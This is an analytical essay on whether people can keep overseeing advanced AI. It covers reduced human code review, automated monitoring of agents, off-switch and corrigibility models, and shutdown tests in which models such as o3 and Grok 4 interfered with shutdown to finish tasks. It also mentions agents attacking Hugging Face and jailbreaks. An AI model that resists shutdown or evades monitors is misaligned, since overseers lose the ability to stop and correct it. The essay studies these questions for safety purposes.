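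The best evidence on workload comes from programming. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a mid-sized software company with 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed (proposed changes to a program, which a colleague normally checks before they go in). By April 2026 the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its earlier level, and AI was writing about 90 per cent of them. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to check.

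| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
| Automated review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The company handed much of the other checking to AI.

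Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes drew about 9 per cent more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same developer. These measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues studied only one company, where developers chose for themselves when to start using AI. The bigger limitation for this argument is that they measured ordinary software development. We can infer little from the rate of reversals about whether the same reviewers would catch code that a machine had written to deceive them.

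Open-source projects show a similar pattern. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests by a person working with an AI closed without any explicit review. Projects approved these changes faster and with less scrutiny when they came from people with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. Reviewing AI-written code may also take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds with AI-generated code than with human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, so the extra effort per change is less certain than the reduction in scrutiny.

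### How much of AI research people still direct

Teams that build AI matter most here because they make the next machine that people will have to supervise. In September 2026 Anthropic published figures on how much of its research its model Claude does. It used a 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation that has rated how far current systems automate more than sixty AI research tasks. At level 3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", doing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises. At level 5, no person takes part.

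Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none of the areas that Anthropic measured had reached level 5. The exact numbers may be imprecise. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to rate AI's work.

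Supervision at this scale is mostly automatic. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, were at work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automated monitor checks each action before it happens. In August it made more than a billion decisions and blocked about one action in 47,000, which comes to over 20,000 blocks. A block doesn't necessarily mean that an agent did something sinister, but with so many blocks it is hard to imagine a policy of stopping everything at the first one.

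A second system reads the agents' transcripts afterwards. It flags about 100,000 a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people. Business Today puts the flagged share at one or two in every thousand, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore see about one transcript in every one to two million through this channel. Researchers presumably also read much of what their own agents produce, but they do so as colleagues who want the result rather than to look for trouble.

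OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a larger role for people. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. People set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, while agents put in 3.1 workdays for each human workday.

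People at OpenAI still direct the research, but the company presents their interventions as steering that the agents needed to succeed, and better agents will need less of it. The interventions are evidence that people remain useful, but we can't infer from them how often people caught an agent doing something harmful. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says this system would work under human supervision, while Fortune (2026) describes one that could run experiments with less human input and set its own research questions, which is a large part of what people now contribute.

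### Why competition may shrink the human share

A software project might take 90 days to write and 10 days to review. If AI cuts the writing to one day, the project takes 11 days, and people spend ten of them on review. A rival that also uses AI but reviews the work in one day finishes in two. Without AI, the careful company would have taken about a tenth longer than this rival, but now it takes more than five times as long.

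This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the overall pace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has already become the constraint at Anthropic. He and colleagues saw one company keep up by routing work around human reviewers, who had not become any faster.

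Conitzer uses a simple game to work out when two developers would start recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors. Starting is worth 1 to the developer that does it, and causes expected damage *r* to both. Whatever the other developer does, each gains by starting if *r* is below 1. Assuming the damage from the two processes adds up, each developer ends up with 1 − 2*r* if both start. When *r* is below one half, this is positive, so both gain by going ahead. When *r* is between one half and 1, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both start although both would be better off if neither did. When *r* is above 1, neither has any reason to start.

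The game changes if one runaway process would do as much damage as two. With *r* above 1, each developer prefers to hold back as long as the other does. But once the other has started, holding back only means missing the benefits. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a duplex that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light a candle if the other didn't, but someone whose neighbour is already lighting candles may as well enjoy some too. He finds it crazy for both to end up lighting candles, and suspects that people would do so only out of habit.

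If the duplex is an accurate model, an agreement to keep people involved would be fairly stable, because no one gains by breaking it. Each side only has to believe that the other is holding back. But companies disagree about *r*, and one that thinks the risk is small will go ahead. Companies can hold back despite competition. OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face, but that was a failure everyone could see.

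### Co-improvement

The strongest current case for teamwork comes from Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, a position paper from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. They start by conceding that AI will in the long run surpass people on every measure by a large margin, and that self-improvement without human guidance is dangerous. They propose that developers stop aiming for AI that does research alone and aim instead for AI that is good at doing research with people. Developers would write benchmarks for how well a model works with humans to choose problems, design experiments and find errors, then train models to do well on them, much as they have already done for coding.

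Weston and Foerster expect this to be faster and safer. For now, humans and AI are good at different things, so together they should find the next breakthrough sooner. People who take part in every step also have more chances to notice that the research is going wrong, and they learn from the research themselves. This is a much better argument than simply appealing to human-AI teams, because Weston and Foerster treat good teamwork as something developers have to build.

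The claim about speed is the easiest to check against evidence, but the paper offers no experiment to support it. The claim matters for safety because companies will keep people involved out of self-interest if teams are faster, but competition will work against the whole proposal if they are slower. Weston and Foerster wrote in December 2025. Two months later Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, and by August it led 26 per cent. That doesn't prove that people have stopped contributing, but people and AI may have complementary skills for only a short time.

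The safety argument also doesn't cover the most important stage, when the system can improve itself. Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to lead to that stage, as the approach they reject would, but with more opportunities for people to guide the system along the way. They want humans to remain a necessary part of every kind of decision, but they don't explain what would keep people necessary once the resulting superintelligence could improve without them.

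They are optimistic that more capable AI will help fix its own safety problems. They think jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules, work because the model isn't capable enough to recognize the trick. That is probably true of some jailbreaks. But Conitzer mentions a finding by Yong and Bach that models trained to reason better could reason themselves out of their safety training.

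Conitzer doesn't discuss co-improvement, but he gives a good reason to doubt that it could last. He argues that if self-improvement takes off, the process may be too fast or the judgements too complex for people to stay involved, even if the AI tries to help them. He compares consulting people at that point to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can tell its owner whether it would rather eat or go for a walk, but it can't help decide which country to live in.

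A supporter could reply that people should hold the research to a pace they can follow. This might work, but competitors would have to agree to it, and there would need to be a way to check that they complied. The Decoder reports that Anthropic describes a milder future in which people keep control of the direction and a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Each employee would then direct the equivalent of 100 to 1,000 workers. Chief executives already do something similar, but with the help of human managers.

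### Merging with machines

Another proposal is to upgrade the human partner. The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that people will merge with their machines, and Elon Musk has presented his company Neuralink's brain implants as a way for humans to keep up with AI. In the strongest version of this proposal, an implant would let a person think fast enough to check a machine's work, and a machine that had become part of a person would have no separate interests to pursue.

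Bostrom doubted in *Superintelligence* that a better connection would achieve this. Human eyes already take in information much faster than the brain can make sense of it, so a faster connection would not speed up the brain's processing. Implants have helped paralysed people move a cursor and produce speech, which is medically valuable but far from thinking at the speed of a machine.

Connecting a machine to a brain doesn't give it human goals either. If an implant could shape what its owner wanted, it could also shape her opinion of whether it was working properly. Russell's concern about machines that change people's preferences is therefore more serious for a brain implant. In *Human Compatible* he also jokes that if humans need brain surgery to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. Someone who believes that superintelligence is coming regardless could fairly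 answer that people should prefer the surgery if the alternative is extinction.

Timing is a harder problem. A company can copy a finished AI model onto thousands of computers in days, whereas surgeons operate on one patient at a time, after years of trials. Unless AI progress slowed greatly, the first people to face a superintelligence would have to control it with the brains they have now.

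## Why a machine might resist being switched off, and designs that remove the reason

Using an off switch requires less of people than teamwork does, because they can stop a machine without understanding what it is doing. But the switch still has to work when someone tries to use it, and the main reason to doubt that it would is an argument about a robot that fetches coffee.

### The coffee robot

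Suppose the robot's only goal is to deliver a cup of coffee, which counts for V in its objective, and that with probability p somebody will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it can expect (1 − p)V. If it first disables the switch, at a cost c in time and effort, it gets V − c. Disabling the switch is the better plan whenever

pV > c

With V at 100 and p at 5 per cent, the robot gains by disabling the switch if doing so loses it less than 5. The calculation involves no fear of death. Russell puts it on his slides as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

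Omohundro (2008) argued that a chess-playing robot would resist shutdown, copy itself onto other machines and grab resources unless its designers took special precautions. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) responds to roboticists who tell nervous visitors that they can always unplug the robot. A robot built only to win chess games can't win any while unplugged, so it has a reason to prevent unplugging. If the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, and nothing in its objective counts against murder. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reports that his nine-year-old nephew follows the logic easily, while members of his audiences have stood up red in the face to object.

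*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) generalised the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some things, including survival, raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom was more careful than some of his followers, writing that agents would care about their survival "to some degree" and under a "fairly wide" range of conditions. He also thought that a software agent would care more about keeping its goals than about keeping any particular body, since it can make exact copies of itself. Such an agent might not resist being switched off on one computer, but only because a copy with the same goals was still running on another.

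### What the argument needs

To resist being switched off, the robot must know about the switch, be able to interfere with it, and still have enough to gain from staying on. Its objective must also contain nothing that outweighs that gain.

Ordinary programs don't know that they can be switched off. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) points out that a chess program searches only among chess moves and that its goal has no meaning outside that search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider being unplugged. This is right about chess programs, so Omohundro's robot has to be a different kind of machine that plans actions in the physical world. An AI agent that can run any command on a computer is closer to that, because the program that stops the agent may be one of the files it can read and change.

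Whether a robot has reason to resist also depends on the means available to it. Russell once imagined a robot with a button that switches off the human, and said the robot will press it if the human has any chance of interfering, "however small". That is true only because pressing the button has no downside for the robot and always works. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, objected that people would retaliate. Suppose an attempt to disable the switch succeeds with probability q, and people always switch the robot off if it fails. Trying is then worth qV and leaving the switch alone is worth (1 − p)V, so the robot gains by trying only if q is greater than 1 − p. If the risk of shutdown is 5 per cent, the attempt has to succeed more than 95 per cent of the time, and if the risk is 0.1 per cent, more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

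So a machine that people rarely interrupt, and that isn't especially good at outwitting them, does best to leave the switch alone. This limits the argument but gives little reassurance about a superintelligence, for which q might be very close to 1. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, reaches a similar view by a more abstract argument. He finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals but doubts that it predicts much, except for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

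Something can also be useful without being worth pursuing. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, observes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't going to try to make that much because of the time it would take and the likelihood of failure. He then imagines a superintelligence with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it would make more often than chance. He finds a bias towards choices that leave less to luck, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later, but no bias towards survival as such.

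This undermines the claim that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive. It is a weaker objection to the coffee robot example, because the robot's goal isn't random. Gallow mentions, but sets aside, the point that a machine trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than something arbitrary. Companies train AI agents to finish long jobs, and a machine usually does better at a long job if it stays on.

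The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, concludes that the leading defences of this argument don't establish a version strong enough to support fears of catastrophe. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* he gives two reasons why a machine might accept being switched off. First, it may have many goals, and staying on can serve one while harming another, such as respecting what people want. Second, a catastrophe would wreck many goals, so a machine that resists shutdown during a coffee run might still accept it when the alternative is the end of civilisation. To conclude that the machine would resist even then, one has to assume that it gives human welfare little or no weight, and that assumption needs its own defence.

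*The Veto Variable* (2026) relies on the argument but concedes part of this. It treats the human power to override a machine as a cost the machine faces whatever its goal, yet grants that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". We can use the inequality pV > c to predict what a machine will do only if we know all three numbers and know that the machine acts on them.

### The objections of LeCun, Pinker and Brooks

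In their 2019 Scientific American article *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then at Facebook, argue that animals have a survival instinct because evolution gave them one, and that AI never went through evolution. They write that intelligence does not produce a drive to dominate any more than horns do. In a passage that Russell quotes, the psychologist Steven Pinker likewise accuses pessimists of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence.

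This is a good objection to fearing a machine like HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it doesn't apply to the coffee robot, which has no instincts and resists shutdown only because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were switched off. Pessimists invite the objection when they talk loosely. Hinton, describing an experiment in which a chatbot learned that it was about to be shut down, said that such systems "want to survive like we do". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) reports that when asked whether the model had a survival instinct, he answered with the argument about subgoals, which is a different and more defensible claim.

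LeCun made a better objection in the Facebook thread that followed the article. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. He wrote that people would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and compared the worry to a fear of cars without brakes. Designers could, for example, subtract a penalty L whenever the robot interferes with its switch. The robot then gains from interfering only if pV > c + L, so a large enough L removes the incentive.

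Interference is hard to define. Cutting a wire clearly counts, but a machine could also talk its owner out of pressing the button, or work so quickly that nobody has time to object. The designers would have to foresee each of these. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued that there are too many caveats to list, and that businesses will want to sell the machines before the list is good enough. Francesca Rossi, who works on AI ethics at IBM, asked why anybody would build machines that don't share human values. Russell answered that people do it all the time, because the standard model assumes a fixed and known objective.

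LeCun replied that people fix bad objectives when they notice them, as they do with laws, and that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a very powerful system. Both are right about the example, but Facebook's engineers could change the objective because the ranking algorithm had no means of stopping them. A capable machine with a fixed goal has the same reason to prevent a change of goal as to prevent shutdown, as Bostrom had argued in 2012. Near the end, LeCun suggested that he and Russell might agree that people can't predict every effect of an objective and must therefore be able to update it. That left the question of how likely people are to accidentally build a powerful machine whose objective they can't change.

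He made several shorter points as well:

- **The robot stops caring once it has delivered the coffee.** This is true, because V is then zero, and it is a good reason to give machines short, limited tasks. But the incentive exists until the coffee arrives, and people also want machines for jobs that never end, such as running a power grid.
- **Subgoals drive behaviour more weakly than built-in goals do.** LeCun's evidence is that orangutans, which mostly live alone, don't seek dominance. For a machine that really does maximise an objective, the pull of a subgoal depends only on how much is at stake, which is pV. For an animal or a trained neural network, LeCun could well be right.
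- **A second machine, built only to stop the first, would always win.** He gave no evidence beyond the maxim that specialised machines beat general ones. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning, took Russell's worry to be that the defenders would have weapons and might have the wrong goals too. LeCun answered that they would be like police with authority only over other machines.
- **No existing AI is autonomous.** LeCun wrote that developers train systems in advance, and that the systems then carry out their task with no regard to the objective. The claim about autonomy is out of date, since agents now plan and act for hours. But a trained model still doesn't necessarily work out pV, or anything like it, before it acts.

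Bengio suspected that the disagreement was partly about standards, and that LeCun and Zador might be content with a 99.9 per cent chance of getting the objective right, while Russell was not. If the remaining 0.1 per cent meant extinction, the expected deaths would be about eight million, which is hard to call negligible. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout), who has proved theorems about power-seeking, complains that both sides missed the real question. They should have asked how probable it is that seeking power is the best plan, or that training produces such behaviour, given what people believe about a machine's objective and its surroundings. Russell had shown that resistance is optimal in one small invented problem, and Zador had replied that such problems are rare, but neither estimated how rare.

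Pinker also trusts what he calls the "culture of safety in advanced societies". Russell answers that this culture produced Chernobyl, and that where it works, it consists of people pointing out what could fail. The second answer is stronger, because even if Pinker is right that engineers will deal with the danger, they would do it by listening to warnings like Russell's.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, argues that any program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had set would also understand that it was causing them problems. Russell replies that the machine may understand this and have no reason to care, because its objective leaves those problems out. A fraudster understands what his victims want and uses that to deceive them. Russell calls the outcome "inevitable", but that is true only of a machine that optimises a fixed and incomplete objective. A machine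 that learned from human examples to do what people mean could use its understanding in the way Brooks expects. Russell's remedy is also a machine that tries to find out what people want.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns this remedy into a small mathematical model, a special case of an assistance game. The robot wants whatever the human wants but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

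Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, if the human knows which case is the true one and chooses rationally.

Waiting is better for the robot because the human blocks bad actions and allows good ones. If she reaches for the switch, the robot learns that the action was a mistake and that being stopped serves its own objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot facing a fully rational human never gains by disabling the switch, and that it strictly gains by leaving the switch alone if it thinks the action could turn out well or badly. They compare this to the general result that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off. The robot can also distinguish a human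 pressing the switch from a lightning strike, which would stop good and bad actions alike.

Real people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, she blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones, and waiting is worth

6(1 − e) − 3.2e = 6 − 9.2e

This is more than 2.8 only while e is below about 0.35. When e is higher, the robot expects to serve her better by bypassing her. A robot that is certain the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for a perfect human and loses 10e by waiting for an imperfect one. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

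The result depends heavily on how confident the robot is. The payoffs in this table are still +10 and −8.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect human | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6.0 | 34.8% |
| 80% | 6.4 | 8.0 | 16.7% |
| 95% | 9.1 | 9.5 | 4.0% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

A machine usually becomes more confident as it learns more about people, which weakens its reason to accept shutdown. This does no harm if the confidence is justified, because a machine that is wrong one time in 100 should perhaps not stop for a person who is wrong one time in ten. But people want an off switch mainly for machines that are confident and wrong.

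Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows when it has more actions to choose from. They also point to a gap in their model, where the robot learns only from the human's decision. If the robot could find out another way whether the action was good, it would get the full 6, more than it gets by waiting for a fallible human, so it might disable the switch, investigate, and decide for itself.

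### What happens when the assumptions change

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) worked out how much waiting is worth, whatever the robot believes and however the human errs. The original model assumed that the robot's beliefs followed a bell curve and that the human erred mostly when little was at stake. Their version can treat the two kinds of human error separately. If the human blocks a good action with probability b and allows a bad one with probability m, waiting in the example is worth 6(1 − b) − 3.2m.

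If the human approves everything, waiting is worth 2.8, the same as acting at once, so the robot loses nothing by asking her. A nervous human gives the robot more reason to bypass her. When the robot is 95 per cent confident, waiting for her is already not worthwhile if she blocks one good action in twenty, even if she never allows a bad one. In an emergency, people would want the operator to err towards switching the machine off, but that kind of mistake gives a confident machine the strongest reason to bypass the operator.

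The original game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, drop this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system, and the AI doesn't. The AI knows whether the available code is old or new, and she doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

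| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, she should refuse on version 1, where the average payoff is −1, and agree on version 2, where it is +2. The average over the four combinations is then 1. They do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. She then knows that any code she is asked about is new, so she agrees only on version 2, and the average rises to 1.75. Even though both are rational and want the same thing, the best arrangement is for the AI to act without asking her half the time.

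Garber and colleagues prove that two obvious remedies, giving the human more information or giving the AI less, can make the AI defer less often under the best arrangement. They also prove that an AI that knows everything the human knows never needs to ask. Today's machines don't know everything people know about their own wishes, but a superintelligence might come to predict those wishes very well.

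Asking the human must also carry no penalty for the robot. Garber and colleagues note that Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the main results depend on this. In the first example, the robot does better not to consult even a human who never makes a mistake if the penalty for consulting her is more than 3.2. For a machine that works thousands of times faster than people, every consultation would be slow.

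Ryan Carey found a more serious problem in 2018, when he examined robots whose programmers had made mistakes in describing what people might care about. Suppose the action harms the human in a way that the programmers left out of that description. The robot then gives no probability to the −8 and is certain of the +10. When the human reaches for the switch, the robot cannot conclude that the action is bad, so it concludes that she is making an error and expects to gain by ignoring her. The off switch therefore fails to stop a harmful action, which is what people want it for.

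*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the problem as a game in which a human signals her preferences and a robot estimates them by machine learning. If the human is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch enabled only if it is uncertain about her preferences. The paper concludes that developers should not build AI on learning methods that don't represent uncertainty, because a model that outputs only its best guess behaves like a robot that is certain.

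A machine could accept shutdown without being uncertain about what people want, although supporters of this approach sometimes claim that such uncertainty is necessary. It is necessary inside the game, but in general a designer could simply reward a machine for obeying a shutdown command. A machine could also be quite certain about human preferences and still accept shutdown, if one of those preferences is for an off switch that works. The game shows one way to get deference, and like any assistance game it assumes that the robot cares about the human's preferences.

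### The shutdown problem

Rewarding a machine for obeying is harder than it sounds. Nate Soares and colleagues studied this problem in their 2015 paper *Corrigibility*. A corrigible machine accepts correction, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* lists their four requirements for such a machine. It should let its programmers change it or turn it off, or help them do so. It should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, such as a faulty shutdown button. It should also keep itself correctable as it develops.

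Suppose the machine's normal work is worth 100 to it, and the designers add a reward for shutting down when somebody presses the button. If the reward is 40, the machine gains by keeping people away from the button, while at 150 it gains by getting somebody to press it, perhaps by frightening them. Only a reward of exactly 100 removes both incentives, and the reward has to keep changing to match the value of the remaining work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that, at best, this method makes a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. An indifferent machine has no reason to repair a broken button, and even a tiny advantage to either option would decide which one it chooses.

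The philosopher Elliott Thornley stated the problem precisely in 2024. He asks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The agent can leave the button alone, lower the chance that somebody presses it, or raise that chance. Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are consistent in several familiar ways (for instance, if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C). He also assumes that it plans ahead by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares about interfering with the button only for the results.

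His first theorem shows that such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to get it pressed if it prefers the opposite. For example, suppose continuing is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 4, and there is a 20 per cent chance that somebody presses the button. Leaving the button alone is worth 8.8 and blocking it is worth 10. His other theorems show that an agent may interfere even if it must sacrifice something to do so, and that a more patient agent will sacrifice more. This fits the coffee robot, since a patient machine counts more of its future work in V.

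Making a robot perfectly indifferent to when it is shut down conflicts with making it competent. Suppose a robot is indifferent between stopping after one hour with 2 cups delivered and stopping after ten hours with 20. If it is competent, it prefers delivering 21 cups in ten hours to delivering 20. It must then also prefer 21 cups in ten hours to 2 cups in one hour, which gives it a reason to prevent an early shutdown.

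Thorstad accepts the theorem but doubts that it shows much about catastrophe. He gives the example of his dog, which wants to eat something it picks up on a walk but prefers to drop it once he asks. A machine could likewise prefer to keep running, yet prefer to stop once somebody tells it to. This is a good answer to the fear that a machine will ignore the off switch, but a weaker one to the fear that it will keep people from pressing it, because a dog that always obeys may also learn to eat where its owner can't see. To prevent that, the machine has to care about not interfering with the switch. That means rejecting one of Thornley's assumptions, and it brings back LeCun's penalty and the difficulty of defining what it covers.

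Thorstad also drops the requirement that the machine never try to cause its own shutdown, since people might be glad if a machine on course for disaster asked them to turn it off. And he cares only about shutdown when the alternative is an existential catastrophe. This second change makes the problem easier in one way, because a machine that wrongly resists shutdown while sorting files does no lasting harm. But nobody can safely test a machine in a real catastrophe, so engineers would have to judge it by how it behaves when little is at stake.

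### A robot with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's own solution drops the assumption that an agent can rank every pair of outcomes, which people often can't do. For example, someone who can't decide between careers as a lawyer and a musician usually still can't decide after the law firm adds $100 to its offer. If she had been exactly indifferent, the extra $100 would have made her choose law.

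He proposes training agents to prefer one outcome to another only when they run for the same length of time in both. The coffee robot would prefer 3 cups to 2 if it ran for one hour either way, and 21 cups to 20 if it ran for ten. It would have no preference between 2 cups in one hour and 20 cups in ten hours, even if one more cup were added to either option.

The robot compares plans separately for each time at which it might stop. Suppose that disabling the switch takes as long as delivering one cup. If the robot disables it, it delivers 1 cup instead of 2 in a one-hour run, and 19 instead of 20 in a ten-hour run. Disabling the switch makes a long run more likely, but the robot gives that no weight. It leaves the switch alone because disabling it would mean less coffee for every length of run, even if staying on could gain it a thousand cups. It still works hard, because for every length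 of run more coffee is better.

This design is more robust than the reward of exactly 100 because it doesn't depend on balancing two numbers. It also doesn't require the robot to be unsure about anything, so it could still work on a machine that knows what people want. However, the robot would have no reason to avoid interfering if doing so left it no worse off, and no reason to repair a broken switch if the repair left it worse off. Training a large model to have these preferences, and checking that it has them, are further problems.

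*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) tries to combine the two approaches. It treats the shutdown problem as an assistance game in which every act carries a shutdown instruction and the robot can also block or cause its own shutdown. It requires people's preferences between acts and their preferences about the shutdown instruction to be independent of each other. Non-Archimedean utilities are values that no amount of something else can outweigh. They could let obedience outrank any number of cups of coffee, which an ordinary penalty can't do. But a machine that puts obedience above everything might spend all its effort on making sure it never misses an instruction.

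Thorstad argues that designs of this kind carry a high "safety tax", meaning that the machine does its job less well. Thornley's robot illustrates how that could happen. If a flat battery counts as just another way of stopping early, the robot has no reason to spend ten minutes recharging, because recharging would mean less coffee for any given length of run. Its designers could add rules about batteries, ice on the path and thieves, but each rule would have to separate the interruptions the robot should avoid from those it should accept. A company whose rivals sell robots that look after themselves would be tempted to skip the design.

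## What AI models have done when told they would be shut down

According to the coffee robot argument, a machine working towards a goal may interfere with its own shutdown. Since 2025, researchers have tested this on language models acting as agents. They give a model a job, announce a shutdown, and record what it does.

### Palisade Research's tests

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the best-known test in 2025. A model worked through a set of maths problems on a computer, fetching each one with a command. After a few problems, the model saw a notice that requesting the next one would shut the machine down. It could make the request anyway and leave the job unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on. *Existential Indifference* (2026) reports a total of more than 100,000 runs across 13 models.

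*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that the three most capable models interfered with a shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time when the prompt didn't tell them to allow it. These were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and Grok 4 from Elon Musk's company xAI. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown to the user's message, GPT-5 stopped interfering and o3 interfered in only 2 per cent of runs, but Grok 4 still did so in 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished reduced its rate to 67 per cent. The rate fell to 2 per cent only when the message added that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

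Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* gives a very different figure for Grok 4, whose rate rose from 93 to 97 per cent under stricter wording. The figures probably differ because the instruction was in a different place. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* notes that Palisade saw more interference when the instruction was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. OpenAI's smaller o4-mini interfered in 23.4 per cent of 1,000 runs with the instruction there. This is awkward for developers, because they would naturally put a rule about shutdown in the system prompt.

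### Google DeepMind's follow-up

Researchers at Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, they describe a similar test in which they ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of five versions.

| What the researchers told the model | Runs in which it complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing in advance about shutdown | 7% |
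| Allow the shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown comes before everything else, and this is how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you after we wipe you | 100% |
| Nothing in advance, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around first or trying to hand in the answers early, so the 93 per cent of runs that Gemini failed were not necessarily sabotage. In the failures they examined after the simple instruction to allow shutdown, Gemini's written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. The clearer wording also ended the interference in o3 and o4-mini, across 500 runs. BlueDot's replication, a one-week student project, found that o4-mini interfered in about 15 per cent of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's.

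The version with the replacement is the most informative, because a model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when the researchers said they would wipe it. But zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. The DeepMind team also tried Palisade's clarified prompts, which worked less well than its own. It acknowledges that the models may have a mild preference for staying on that the test was too noisy to detect.

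A commenter objected that the models did work out that avoiding shutdown would help with the task, but gave this less weight than an explicit order. One of the researchers replied that the test is evidence only of models obstructing a shutdown to finish a particular job, which is different from a general tendency, acquired in training, to stay switched on.

The commenter is right that conflicting instructions don't refute the coffee robot argument, which never assumed a survival instinct. But one clear sentence outweighed the incentive, which is roughly what LeCun expected designers to achieve with a safeguard. The results therefore support the claim that a task can give a machine a reason to resist shutdown, but are little evidence that this is hard to fix in present models.

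Thorstad gives further reasons not to infer a catastrophe from Palisade's results. There was only one task, no one would have been harmed in it, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4 once the models were instructed to comply. However, o4-mini's rate of 23.4 per cent weakens the point about Grok 4.

### Anthropic's replacement tests

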